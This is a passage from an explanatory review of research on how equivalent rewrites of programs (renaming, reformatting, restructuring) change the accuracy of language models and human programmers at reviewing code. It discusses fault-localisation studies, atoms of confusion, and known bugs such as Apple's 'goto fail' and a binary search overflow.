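Some mistakes persisted through both repeated runs and changes to the text. GPT-5.4 got six cases wrong in all five runs, and it got all six wrong again after the harmless additions.

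This result may not generalise, for several reasons. The additions were mild and did not rename variables, change loops or reorder statements. The researchers altered only the original program, which serves here as part of the specification, and not the faulty one. The programs averaged 11 lines, and GPT-5.4 answered without using its extended reasoning. Every case was faulty, so the experiment did not measure how often the models reject correct refactorings.

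The scoring was also stricter than a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", because a model had to identify the right type of fault and, for a change in behaviour, write a test that demonstrated it. GPT-5.4 made 66 errors across its five runs. It called the faulty refactoring safe in only 26 of them, a false acceptance rate of about 2%. In the other 40, it rejected the program but named the wrong type of fault or wrote a test that did not work. For some of the corrections in the table, the model may therefore have rejected the program both times and changed only the fault type or the test.

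A reviewer can accept some equivalent versions of a buggy program and reject others, at least among the older reviewers that Moon and colleagues tested, but nobody has measured how often this happens. The evidence is weakest for the case that would help a student most, in which a reviewer repeatedly accepts a subtle bug in one version and repeatedly rejects it in another. Even then, the reviewer might reject the program for a reason unrelated to the bug.

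## Is the same bug found in every version?

Asking a model to name the faulty line, a task called fault localisation, shows more directly whether it has found the bug. Researchers have also asked models to predict what a program returns for a given input, which tests whether a model can follow the code at all. Both tasks differ from giving a verdict. In fault localisation, the model is told that the program is wrong, so it can pick the wrong line but cannot accept a faulty program as correct.

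### Faults located and then lost

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*. They began with 1,307 programs, 637 in Python and 670 in Java, each at least 50 lines long and paired with a plain-English specification. They planted one-line faults of four types: a loop range that is off by one, a misplaced return statement, a switched "and" or "or", and a switched arithmetic operator. They then gave the faulty programs and their specifications to ten language models and asked them to name the faulty line. They discarded any fault that none of the ten models located, because its specification might be too vague.

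Even so, the models missed most of the faults. The simple average of the published success rates across models and fault types is about 25%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the best, located between 32% and 83% of the faults, depending on the language and the type of fault.

Each time a model found a bug, the researchers rewrote the program and gave it to the same model again, without any record of the first attempt. They inserted code that never runs, replaced comments or variable names with misleading ones, and, in Java only, changed the order of the functions. They also combined these changes, varied where they made them, and applied them up to eight times in one program. The model being tested wrote the unused code, comments and names itself. The experiment had 750,013 tasks in total. The models failed to find the same bug in the rewritten program in 78% of cases.

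In one example, a program had to place queens on a chessboard so that none could attack another. The researchers planted a bug in the check of one diagonal, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet found it. They then renamed the main function "howManyQueens" and the board "final_result", and added a misleading comment. This time Claude blamed a line that stores a solution. In the paper, that line stores an empty list instead of the board, so it may be a second bug, although the printed code is abridged.

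### What the 78% counts

The 78% is a share of rewritten programs, and many of them can contain the same bug. If every bug had the same number of rewritten versions, then for at least 78% of the bugs, the model would have missed the bug in at least one version. Each of these bugs gives a mixed family, meaning that the model found the bug in the original but missed it in a rewrite.

The same arithmetic is less encouraging for a student, because an average loss of 78% means that at least 56% of the faults were lost in more than half of their rewritten versions. A student that followed the majority verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" would get those families of versions wrong. It would have a slightly better chance with fault localisation, since the wrong answers may be spread over many lines while the right answers are all the same line.

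Chance could again explain much of the loss, because Haroon and colleagues, like Crupi and colleagues, report no second run on the unchanged programs. With success rates of about a quarter, random variation alone could produce a loss of up to about 75%. But rewriting seems to have had some effect too. As the number of changes rose from one to eight, the average success rate fell from 43% to 29% in Python and from 16% to 9% in Java.

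Some of that effect may come from models miscounting lines rather than misunderstanding the code. The prompt that Haroon and colleagues print does not show whether the lines were numbered. If a model had to count them, comments and unused code inserted above the fault would make a miscount more likely. Of the faults that the models located, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to weaker attention to later code, but miscounting would produce the same pattern.

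The bigger limitation is that the researchers stopped following a fault for a model once that model missed it in the original program. The experiment therefore could not record faults that a model missed at first but found after a rewrite, or faults that it missed in every version. It provides evidence that many families are mixed, but only among bugs the reviewer had found in the original program. Crupi and colleagues made the same kind of selection when they studied verdicts.

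A better design tests every bug repeatedly in both forms. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), the researchers asked each model to repair each bug ten times in its original form and ten times after rewriting, using a separate chat for each attempt. The comparison then includes both bugs that the model rarely repairs and bugs that it usually repairs.

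### Wrong answers that a rewrite puts right

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, followed programs that models got wrong as well as those they got right. They asked nine models to predict the output of Python functions from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval. The five rewrites were renaming variables, swapping if/else branches, turning for-loops into while-loops, mirroring comparisons (`n % 2 == 0` became `0 == n % 2`), and "unrolling" loops by moving the last one or two iterations into separate code after the loop.

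One function starts with a list-like set called `arr` that contains only the number 1, and uses a loop to add numbers until the set has n members. For n = 1 the loop never runs, and the function returns 1. SemCoder, a model trained to reason through a program's execution, predicted this correctly but failed when `arr` was renamed to `eAJMfVcq`.

The paper reports that performance fell by up to 70% after rewriting. This figure is misleading because it counts correct predictions as a share of the whole benchmark, including programs that a given rewrite cannot change. A function without a loop has no unrolled version, so the model can't get that version right. An earlier version of the paper covers six of the models and gives success rates that never fall by more than eight points. Averaging its results over the six models gives the following changes:

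| Rewrite | Average change on LiveCodeBench, in points | Average change on CRUXEval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| rename variables | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| mirror comparisons | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| for-loop to while-loop | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| unroll loops | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| swap if/else branches | −4.2 | −2.8 |

Renaming and mirroring comparisons hardly changed the average, while changes to loops and branches lowered it somewhat more. The large loss the current version reports for mirrored comparisons therefore probably comes from the denominator.

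These averages are small, but many individual predictions changed. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also counted the programs that a model got wrong in the original form but right in at least one rewritten version. The table shows this count for four models on CRUXEval, as a share of the whole benchmark.

| Model | Wrong on the original | Corrected in at least one rewrite | Wrong in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
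| SemCoder | 49.4% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 40.4% | 13.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 23.2% | 15.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0% | 4.6% | 9.4% |

Three of these models repeated about two-thirds of their mistakes in every version. The proportions were quite different on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen2.5-Coder misjudged 37.4% of the programs in their original form, including 29.4% that it judged correctly in at least one rewrite.

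The number of corrections is an upper estimate of how much rewriting helped. Each program could have up to two versions of each rewrite, so a model had many more chances to answer correctly than it had on the original text. Renaming produced the most corrections, but it also applies to almost every program. Correct answers can also come from flawed reasoning. When the researchers read the explanations on LiveCodeBench, they found flawed logic behind 10% to 50% of the correct predictions by models trained for code.

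### Thirty-one answers lost and sixty gained

*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) tested two small models on hardware designs. The models were set to always choose their most likely next word, which removed random variation, so any change in their answers came from the rewrite.

SystemVerilog is a language for designing and checking chips, and an assertion is a machine-checkable statement about how a design must behave. Suppose a design sets x to y if a is true, and otherwise sets x to z if b is true. The assertion for the second case must require that b is true and a is false, so a model that omits the condition on a has misinterpreted the branches.

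Aditi took 40 designs containing 295 such assignments and used logic to check whether each assertion had the right condition. The three rewrites reversed the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", replaced names with neutral labels such as `id_000`, and added redundant parentheses. Two designs had no conditions to reorder.

| Model | Rewrite | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
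|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | reorder conditions | 19 of 196 (10%) | 11 of 84 (13%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | rename | 21 of 206 (10%) | 18 of 89 (20%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | add parentheses | 45 of 206 (22%) | 12 of 89 (13%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | reorder conditions | 24 of 149 (16%) | 38 of 131 (29%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | rename | 31 of 159 (19.5%) | 60 of 136 (44%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | add parentheses | 43 of 159 (27%) | 31 of 136 (23%) |

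Changing to neutral names raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 53.9% to 63.7%, but the model also got wrong almost a fifth of the assignments it had answered correctly under the original names. It answered 128 assignments correctly under both sets of names and 76 wrongly under both. The other 91, which it answered correctly under only one set, would be mixed families, and a student trained on the two answers to each would have no majority to follow.

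Redundant parentheses caused the most losses in both models, even though they only make the existing grouping explicit. Aditi read 30 of the lost answers and found that most had dropped or inverted a condition from an earlier branch. Two of the 30 didn't follow the required format.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a harmless rewrite can correct an answer as well as spoil one. But the sample is small, and answers about the same design are not independent. DeepSeek gained 9.8 points after renaming, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 21.6. Writing an assertion is also a different task from spotting a bug, although both require the model to work out when a line of code runs.

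### Neutral names and misleading names

Renaming a variable can either remove a clue to its purpose, as a neutral name like `var0` does, or supply a false one. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of renaming in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. To create misleading names, they replaced the names of a program's variables and functions with names from an unrelated program. They changed only names defined inside the program, so its behaviour stayed the same.

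In one test, a model chose between two descriptions of a program. One was correct, and the other described the program that had supplied the misleading names. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
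| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with neutral names, so unfamiliar names alone had little effect on them. Misleading names drew all four towards the false description. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that calculates the average distance of a list's numbers from their mean. It succeeded with the original names and with neutral ones. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, although the existing lines calculated a mean.

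The effect of renaming depends on whether the task requires the model to infer a program's purpose. When Shen and colleagues asked for a variable's type, such as a number or a list, and the surrounding code was enough to determine it, renaming the variable changed accuracy by only −3.2 to +2.2 points. Checking a program against its specification can involve both kinds of task, so a name might affect a model's judgement about what a whole function does without affecting its judgement about a single line.

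The researchers tried two kinds of remedy and measured the results on one-sentence summaries of code. Showing larger models examples with altered names, or telling them to replace all names with neutral ones before answering, recovered part of the loss. The researchers also trained smaller models on code with neutral names. For one of these, CodeT5, this raised the score with misleading names from 11.7 to 15.0 on a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference summary, but lowered the score with original names from 22.6 to 20.9. Training on an equal mixture of original and neutral names preserved the score with original names but raised the score with misleading names only to 12.3. No remedy closed the gap, though all the models are several generations old.

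### GPT-5.2 and a drop without any rewriting

Experiments on stronger models have given contradictory results. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked 14 models to predict the outputs of rewritten CRUXEval programs. They restructured the programs, for instance by changing loops or inserting unused code, and replaced the names in them with common but irrelevant ones from real projects. Most of the smaller models lost only a few points, but GPT-5.2, a flagship model from December 2025, lost 23.

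| What the model received | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| original programs | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| restructured programs | 88% | 76% | 96% |
| renamed programs | 94% | 76% | 98% |
| original programs with longer instructions | 97% | 76% | 99% |

The last row comes from a separate test on 684 of the programs. The researchers left the code and the inputs unchanged but told the models to keep track of types and to consider whether the program would crash. GPT-5.2 fell to 76% here too. It now wrongly predicted a crash in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly. Spiess and colleagues could not explain the rest of the fall.

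The same drop occurs without any rewriting, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 depends on a program's names or layout. The model may have memorised parts of this public benchmark in its usual form, so that any change, even to the instructions, removed the advantage. Its score also depends on the experimental set-up. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska recorded 86% for GPT-5.2 and 77% for Gemini 3 on the original CRUXEval programs, whereas both models scored 99% here. These differences between the two laboratories are larger than most of the rewriting effects that either measured.

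### Current models on short programs

In the newest fault-localisation experiment, results changed very little between versions of a program. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 one-line faults in 144 Python solutions to contest problems. They rewrote each faulty program according to five recipes and used tests to check that the fault still caused the same failure. In October 2026 they gave every version twice to three current models: Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 from OpenAI, and Qwen 3.8, which they ran on their own server. They kept faults in the experiment even if a model had missed them in the original program.

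| Model | Faults located in original programs | Faults located in rewritten programs |
|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Off-by-one faults, the kind in the temperature function, were the hardest for Luna 6 to locate. It found 96.4% of them in the original programs and 93.8% in the rewritten ones.

The type of rewrite mattered in much the same way as in the earlier study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska. Replacing names with single letters made no clear difference to any of the three models. Changing loops and putting double negatives into conditions lowered the scores of Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 by between 2.1 and 3.8 points. Under the two recipes that made these changes, Luna 6 gave 116 wrong answers, 91 of them about faults it had located in both attempts at the original. In most of these 91 answers, it blamed a condition with a double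 negative, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. The model seems to have mistaken odd-looking code for faulty code. A reviewer might wrongly reject version 3 of the temperature function for the same reason when its loop is right.

Adding unused code had almost no effect here, although it did the most damage in both languages of the changes that Haroon and colleagues made. One recipe made the programs about five times as long by adding unused code, pointless conditions and generic comments, and success rates stayed within about a point of the originals. Daxerer and colleagues cite a study of 438 Java bugs in which rewriting cut the number of correct repairs by 49%, and many of the models' edits targeted unused code or rewritten conditions. In another repair study they cite, renaming local variables did the most harm, so the ranking of rewrites depends on the task as well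 as the model.

Better models cannot explain all of the difference between a 78% loss and a loss of at most 1.5 points. Daxerer and colleagues used much shorter programs, typically 8 to 19 lines before rewriting, compared with an average of about 250 in the study by Haroon and colleagues. Their specifications were precise, the lines were numbered, and the problems came from a public collection intended for training code models. The scoring also matters, since Luna 6's loss after rewriting grew from 1.5 to 8.8 points when Daxerer and colleagues accepted only the exact line instead of any line of the faulty statement. Within this experiment, though, the strongest model was the only one unaffected by rewriting.

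Running the program made the models' success at finding faults depend even less on how it was written. When encouraged to execute the code and step through it, Luna 6 located 98.8% of the faults in rewritten programs and Qwen 3.8 located 99.2%, almost exactly as many as in the originals. The models processed 15 to 27 times as much text this way as they did by reading alone.

Of Luna 6's 116 wrong answers, 91 were new mistakes. These would be among the easiest for a student to correct, because the model usually found the same bug in the original and under the milder rewrites. The other 25 involved bugs that it had already missed at least once in the original. Daxerer and colleagues do not report how many bugs a model missed in every version, and with success rates this close to 100%, their programs contain few bugs subtle enough to test this.

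## Human readers and confusing but equivalent code

A weak reviewer can also be a person. Programmers often misread small, ordinary pieces of code, and researchers have measured how much less often they misread an equivalent version.

An atom of confusion is a very small code pattern that leads many programmers to expect the wrong output and has a clearer equivalent that fewer of them misread. For example, C, Java and several related languages have an operator, `++`, that adds one to a variable. Suppose a program hands out numbered tickets, and `next` is 5:

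```c
ticket = next++;
```

This line sets `ticket` to 5 and then raises `next` to 6. Some readers think that it adds one first and sets `ticket` to 6, which is what `ticket = ++next;` would do. Two separate lines are harder to misread:

```c
ticket = next;
next = next + 1;
```

A reviewer with this misconception can make either kind of mistake. If the specification gives each visitor the current number before the counter goes up, the reviewer rejects the one-line version even though it is correct. If visitors should get the number after the counter goes up, the reviewer accepts the one-line version even though it is incorrect. The reviewer would judge the two-line version correctly in both cases, so the family is mixed.

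### Fifteen patterns that programmers misread

Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code*, collected 19 patterns suspected of confusing programmers from winners of a contest for the most confusing C programs. They wrote 63 pairs of tiny programs, about four lines each, in which one program contained one of the patterns and the other did the same thing without it. Each of 73 participants worked out by hand what 84 of the 126 programs would print.

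Fifteen of the patterns caused significantly more errors than their equivalents. These six cover the range:

| Pattern | Example | Clearer equivalent | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| number written in base 8 | `printf("%d", 013)` | `printf("%d", 11)` | 0.60 |
| assignment used as a value | `V1 = V2 = 3;` | `V2 = 3; V1 = V2;` | 0.42 |
| increment after the variable | `V1 = V2++;` | `V1 = V2; V2 += 1;` | 0.34 |
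| comma operator | `V3 = (V1 += 1, V1);` | `V1 += 1; V3 = V1;` | 0.23 |
| missing curly braces | `if (V) F(); G();` | `if (V) { F(); } G();` | 0.14 |
| number used as a condition | `if (4 % 2)` | `if ((4 % 2) != 0)` | 0.10 |

In C, a leading zero means a number is in base 8, so 013 is 1 × 8 + 3, or 11. Readers' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower on code with this pattern than on code without it. When a number was used as a condition, accuracy was 10 points lower.

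Each participant read 84 programs drawn from 63 pairs, and so saw both versions of at least 21 pairs. If the 60-point gap also holds for the pairs that one person saw in both versions, then in at least 60% of those cases the person read the clear version correctly and the confusing one incorrectly.

Four patterns had no reliable effect. One was code that doesn't change the result, such as `V1 = 1; V1 = 2;`. Unused code did mislead the language models that Haroon and colleagues tested, but their programs were much longer.

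In a second experiment, the researchers tidied the formatting of four of the contest programs and asked 43 people to trace them. Some received a version with the atoms and others a version without them. Those who read the version without atoms gave up a quarter as often and were five times as likely to predict the entire output correctly.

Atoms, the confusing patterns found in deliberately strange contest programs, are also common in ordinary code. Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, searched 14 popular C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, and found an average of one atom for every 23 lines. Projects with more atoms also had more security vulnerabilities, but this doesn't show that misreading caused them, since complicated projects might have more of both.

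### The same experiment in Java

Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the first experiment with 132 computer science students, mostly in their first year. Each student predicted the output of up to seven programs and never saw both versions of the same one. Seven of the 14 patterns caused significantly more errors:

| Pattern | Wrong answers with the pattern | Wrong answers on the clearer version |
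|---|---|---|
| logical operator used to decide what runs | 22 of 27 (81%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| number written in base 8 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| conversion between types of number | 13 of 23 (57%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| increment after the variable | 17 of 31 (55%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| misleading indentation without braces | 17 of 33 (52%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |
| increment before the variable | 17 of 34 (50%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |
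| missing curly braces | 13 of 32 (41%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

Bad indentation caused few errors when the braces were in place. Two of 33 answers were wrong, compared with none of 24 for the well-indented version.

One of the 14 patterns, reusing a variable for a second purpose, doesn't belong in a study of equivalent programs, because the two versions behave differently. On the other 13 patterns, the students were wrong about 36% of the confusing programs and 10% of the clear ones.

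The two programs in the experiment's type-conversion pair were equivalent, but a tool that applied this rewrite everywhere would change the behaviour of some other programs. Java turns 1.99 into the whole number 1 whether the programmer converts it directly or rounds it down first. For −1.99, direct conversion gives −1, but rounding down first gives −2.

Langhout and Aniche also showed students both versions side by side and asked which was more confusing. For numbers in base 8, eight of 18 students chose `Integer.parseInt("13", 8)`, the supposedly clear version, and five chose `013`. Yet students made fewer mistakes with the `parseInt` version, so the style reviewers say they prefer may not be the one they read more accurately.

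### Right answers from wrong beliefs

In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) asked five students and nine professional programmers to think aloud while working through eight small programs each. The students made 14 mistakes in 40 attempts, while the professionals made three in 72. All the mistakes were on programs with a suspected atom of confusion. The sample is small, but it suggests that students' error rates overestimate those of experienced reviewers.

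Only ten of the 17 mistakes came solely from the pattern the researchers had suspected. One student ignored the zero in `013` and answered 13. Another was told afterwards that the number was in base 8, then added 1 and 8 and got 9.

Some right answers also rested on mistaken beliefs. In C, any number except zero counts as true, and "and" (`&&`) takes precedence over "or" (`||`). One professional believed that the two had equal precedence and that C worked from left to right. This belief gives the right answer, true, for the condition `0 && 1 || 2`. The equivalent condition `2 || 1 && 0` is also true, but someone working from left to right would read it as `(2 || 1) && 0`, which is false.

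A single, stable misconception can therefore produce a mixed family, and the reviewer's correct verdicts may be lucky. Luck makes little difference to a student that receives only the verdicts, because a correct label is equally useful either way. But a correct verdict on one version may not show that the reviewer understood the program.

### Searching for defects

In several experiments on names, people looked for a defect instead of predicting an output. In *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code* (2016), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt gave 72 professional C# developers 15-line functions in which the names were whole words, abbreviations or single letters. The developers found defects faster when the names were whole words.

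In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found a defect in a program's behaviour about 14% faster with longer, more descriptive names than with short ones. With the descriptive names, they also spent more time on the lines before the defect and changed reading direction less often. The advantage disappeared when they searched for a syntax error, which a reader can find without understanding what the code does.

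These tasks are closer to code review, but the participants knew there was a defect to find, and the main measure was speed. A reviewer in a hurry might miss a bug that takes longer to find, but slower reading does not always mean more mistakes. Langhout and Aniche cite an experiment by Ajami and colleagues with 220 professional programmers, in which the time participants took to understand code was not related to how many errors they made. The same experiment found that loops were harder to understand than if statements, negations made conditions harder, and loops counting down were harder than loops counting up. Rewriting tools often make changes of this kind.

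### Brain responses and model surprise

People may not notice that code has misled them. Bergum, Maurer and colleagues (2024), in *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 24 people as each read 72 short Java programs, half of which contained an atom of confusion. Participants gave the right output for 88% of the clear programs and only 70% of the confusing ones, but they rated nearly as many of the confusing programs as easy (82%, compared with 86% of the clear ones). A reviewer's stated confidence would therefore be a poor way to find these mistakes.

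One of the confusing programs looks like this:

```java
boolean V1 = true;
boolean V2 = false;
int R = 3;
if (V1)
    if (V2)
        R = R + 2;
else
    R = R + 4;
```

The indentation suggests that the `else` belongs to the first `if`, which would leave R at 3. In Java it belongs to the nearest `if`, so R becomes 7. The paper's explanation reverses these two answers.

Electrodes over the front of the head recorded a more positive voltage 0.39 to 0.66 seconds after a reader first looked at an atom than after a first look at the clear equivalent. Readers of ordinary text show a similar response to a word that is unexpected but makes sense, as when someone buys a necklace for a woman's "collection" instead of her "birthday".

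In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) compared these recordings with the predictions of a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A language model processes code as a series of short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researchers defined a token's surprise as one divided by the probability the model had assigned to it, so a token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 2, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 100.

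The model's surprise was higher at the atoms than at the matching places in the clear versions. Greater surprise also went with a stronger brain response among the confusing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.47, but the correlation among the clear programs was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

Abdelsalam and colleagues conclude that people and models are similarly confused, but they did not ask the model what any of the programs did. A model can assign `next++` a low probability in a particular place and still correctly predict what it does.

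### Atoms that did not mislead the models

*Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (Van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) tested understanding directly in a pilot study. GPT-5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3.5 had to predict the output of C++ code taken from three widely used libraries, in versions with and without each atom. None of the three models was its maker's strongest.

The comma operator, operator precedence and increments before or after a variable did not lower any model's score. Numbers in base 8 lowered GPT-5.3's score from five right answers out of five to two, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from five to four. Missing braces lowered both models' scores from five to four.

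Five programs per pattern are enough to detect only large effects. GPT-5.3 got three of its ten answers wrong across the two versions of the base-8 programs. If the pattern made no difference, all three mistakes would still fall on the confusing version about one time in 12. A model that misread some other pattern a third of the time would have a 13% chance of getting all five programs right.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain 20 examples of each pattern in words. Nearly all the explanations were correct, though accuracy fell to 90% for numbers in base 8, again because the models treated them as decimal. A correct general description of a program is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out exactly what the program does.

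### From a predicted output to a verdict

Most of the human error rates above come from output prediction, so they are not direct measures of how often readers misjudge correctness. A misreading changes the verdict only if the specification allows either the program's actual behaviour or the behaviour the reader expects, but not both. Suppose the ticket program only has to give every visitor a different number. A reader who thinks `next++` hands out 6, 7 and 8, when it actually hands out 5, 6 and 7, will still correctly accept the program, because the numbers are all different in both cases.

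A reviewer can also predict every output correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, like the one who misremembered the rule in specification C. That reviewer made a requirement error, a mistake about what the code should do. Output prediction measures only reading errors, which are mistakes about what the code does.

To predict an output, people have to work through each step, whereas a reviewer may skim a line that looks familiar. Most of the atom experiments also used names such as `V1`, while real code has names and context that suggest what the programmer intended. These could help a reviewer correct a misreading, or could lead them to see the intended behaviour instead of the actual one.

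A direct test would give reviewers different versions of the same program without telling them that it contains a bug. *First Come First Served* (2022) used this kind of design to study how file order affects code review. Participants reviewed a change to five files, two of which contained planted defects they had not been told about. The researchers randomly chose which of these two files came first and which came last, and recorded who found which defect. An experiment on equivalent programs could randomly vary the code inside the files instead of their order. It would also need correct programs, to count how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

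### When a model learns from human misreadings

A pattern that misleads people but not models is promising for pseudolabel correction. A student that understands both ticket programs has a reason to treat them alike, and if it does, it follows the majority verdict.

The Java results give a rough idea of what could happen if every wrong output led to a wrong verdict and a different person judged each copy. For an increment after the variable, 55% of verdicts on the confusing version and 9% of verdicts on the clear version would be wrong. With equal numbers of each, 32% of all verdicts would be wrong, and the student would learn the right answer. It would still learn the right answer until about 90% of the copies used the confusing version.

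Numbers in base 8 are much less favourable. The error rates are 80% with the pattern and 45% without it, so an equal mixture would give 63% wrong verdicts, and the student would learn the right answer only if fewer than about 13% of the copies contained the pattern. The student's own knowledge may not help much either, because GPT-5.3 misread this pattern most clearly. Writing the number as `11` might work better than the longer Java expression that Langhout and Aniche used.

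A single reviewer with a fixed misconception would produce a different pattern of errors. If the reviewer misjudged every copy containing `next++` and no others, the student would be right as long as fewer than half the copies contained it. Adding clear versions could therefore correct the reviewer's mistake, while adding renamed copies of the one-line version would reinforce it.

Even a student that understands both versions might not treat them alike during training. The surprise that Abdelsalam and colleagues measured shows that a model's predictions can differ at an atom, and `++` is easy to recognise anyway. The student could learn to reproduce the reviewer's wrong verdicts wherever `++` appears, as students in Burns and colleagues' experiments did with errors that were easy to imitate. None of the atom experiments trained a model on people's verdicts, so nobody knows how often a student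 would correct these misreadings rather than copy them.

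## Which bugs become visible when a program is rewritten

Mistakes about what a program does (reading errors) come mainly from its text, while mistakes about what it should do (requirement errors) come mainly from the specification.

Equivalent rewriting changes a program's text but not what it does. A reviewer who correctly works out what every version in a variant family does, and keeps the same idea of the requirement throughout, must therefore give them all the same verdict. If a requirement error makes that verdict wrong, it is wrong for the whole family. If the verdicts within a family differ, a reviewer with a fixed idea of the requirement must have misread at least one version.

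When a reviewer misreads one of two equivalent versions of a program, the wrong verdict may be on the other version. Under specification C for the temperature function, readings at or above the limit count as high. A reviewer who thinks only readings above the limit count as high will wrongly accept `readings[i] > limit`. If the same reviewer misreads the equivalent `not readings[i] <= limit` as "at or above the limit", the two mistakes cancel out and the reviewer rightly rejects the program.

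Rewriting a program can correct a reviewer's mistake about the requirements when something in the program caused the mistake. In experiments by Moon and colleagues, a judge relied on an inaccurate comment about the task and so rejected a correct program. Deleting the comment removes the source of the mistake without changing the program's behaviour. But if the reviewer has misunderstood the specification, no change to the program will correct that.

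The table shows how far five kinds of rewrite help expose four real bugs. The rewrites are renaming, reformatting, reordering, restructuring, and spelling out operations that the language performs implicitly.

| Bug | Reviewer's error | Rewrite that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's "goto fail": a repeated line skips a security check | thinks the repeated line runs only after an error | reformatting, or deleting code that can never run |
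| Binary search: a midpoint overflows in very long arrays | thinks `+` always gives the ordinary sum | writing out 32-bit wraparound |
| Heartbleed: a missing length check leaks memory | does not notice that the check is absent | none of the standard ones, though a more informative name might help |
| "1 or 50": a program accepts two values instead of a range | misunderstands the rule | none |

### A repeated line in Apple's security code

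In February 2014, Apple repaired a fault in the code that its phones and computers used for secure connections. A server proves its identity by signing some data, and the user's device checks the signature. As ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) explains, the function that made this check contained a repeated line. In simplified form, with shorter names, the code was:

```c
if ((err = update_hash(params)) != 0)
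    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if ((err = finish_hash()) != 0)
    goto fail;
```

`goto fail` jumps to the end of the function, which returns `err`. In C, an `if` without braces controls only the next statement, so the first `goto fail` runs only after an error, and the second runs whenever there is no error. The second jump skips the rest of the check while `err` is still 0, which means success, so the function reports that the signature is valid. An attacker could present a genuine server's certificate without having the matching private key.

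An automatic formatter would add the braces and move the second jump to the left:

```c
if ((err = update_hash(params)) != 0) {
    goto fail;
}
goto fail;
```

Langhout and Aniche tested a similar contrast on students, who often misread the badly indented version but never the clear one.

Deleting unreachable code makes the bug even more obvious. Everything between the second `goto fail` and the end of the function disappears, so the function meant to verify signatures contains no verification. Renaming the label from `fail` to `finish` helps less. It removes a false hint that the function is about to report a failure, but the indentation is still misleading. The statements can't be reordered, because each one runs only if the earlier ones have not jumped away.

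Reformatting a program doesn't require knowing about the bug, and a compiler can find the misleading layout automatically. Red Hat (2016) describes a warning added to version 6 of the GCC compiler. GCC warns when an `if` or a loop without braces controls a single statement and the next statement has the same indentation. The warning catches Apple's bug, and it soon found others in a Linux performance tool and in elfutils, a set of programs for inspecting compiled code. Wheeler also lists reformatting among the simple countermeasures to deliberately misleading code.

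### A sum that turns negative

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle position, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a bug in the version that Bloch wrote for Java's standard library:

```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

The bug stayed in the library for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program. Jon Bentley's well-known textbook *Programming Pearls* contained the same mistake in a program that Bentley had proved correct and tested. He misread the line, writing that it sets the midpoint to the average of the two positions, rounded down, which it doesn't always do.

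Java's ordinary whole numbers have 32 bits and go up to 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps around, which means that Java subtracts 4,294,967,296 from it. Suppose a search runs between positions 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 of a huge array:

- the true sum is 3,500,000,000
- after wraparound it is −794,967,296
- half of that is −397,483,648.

The right midpoint is 1,750,000,000. Since an array has no negative positions, the program crashes.

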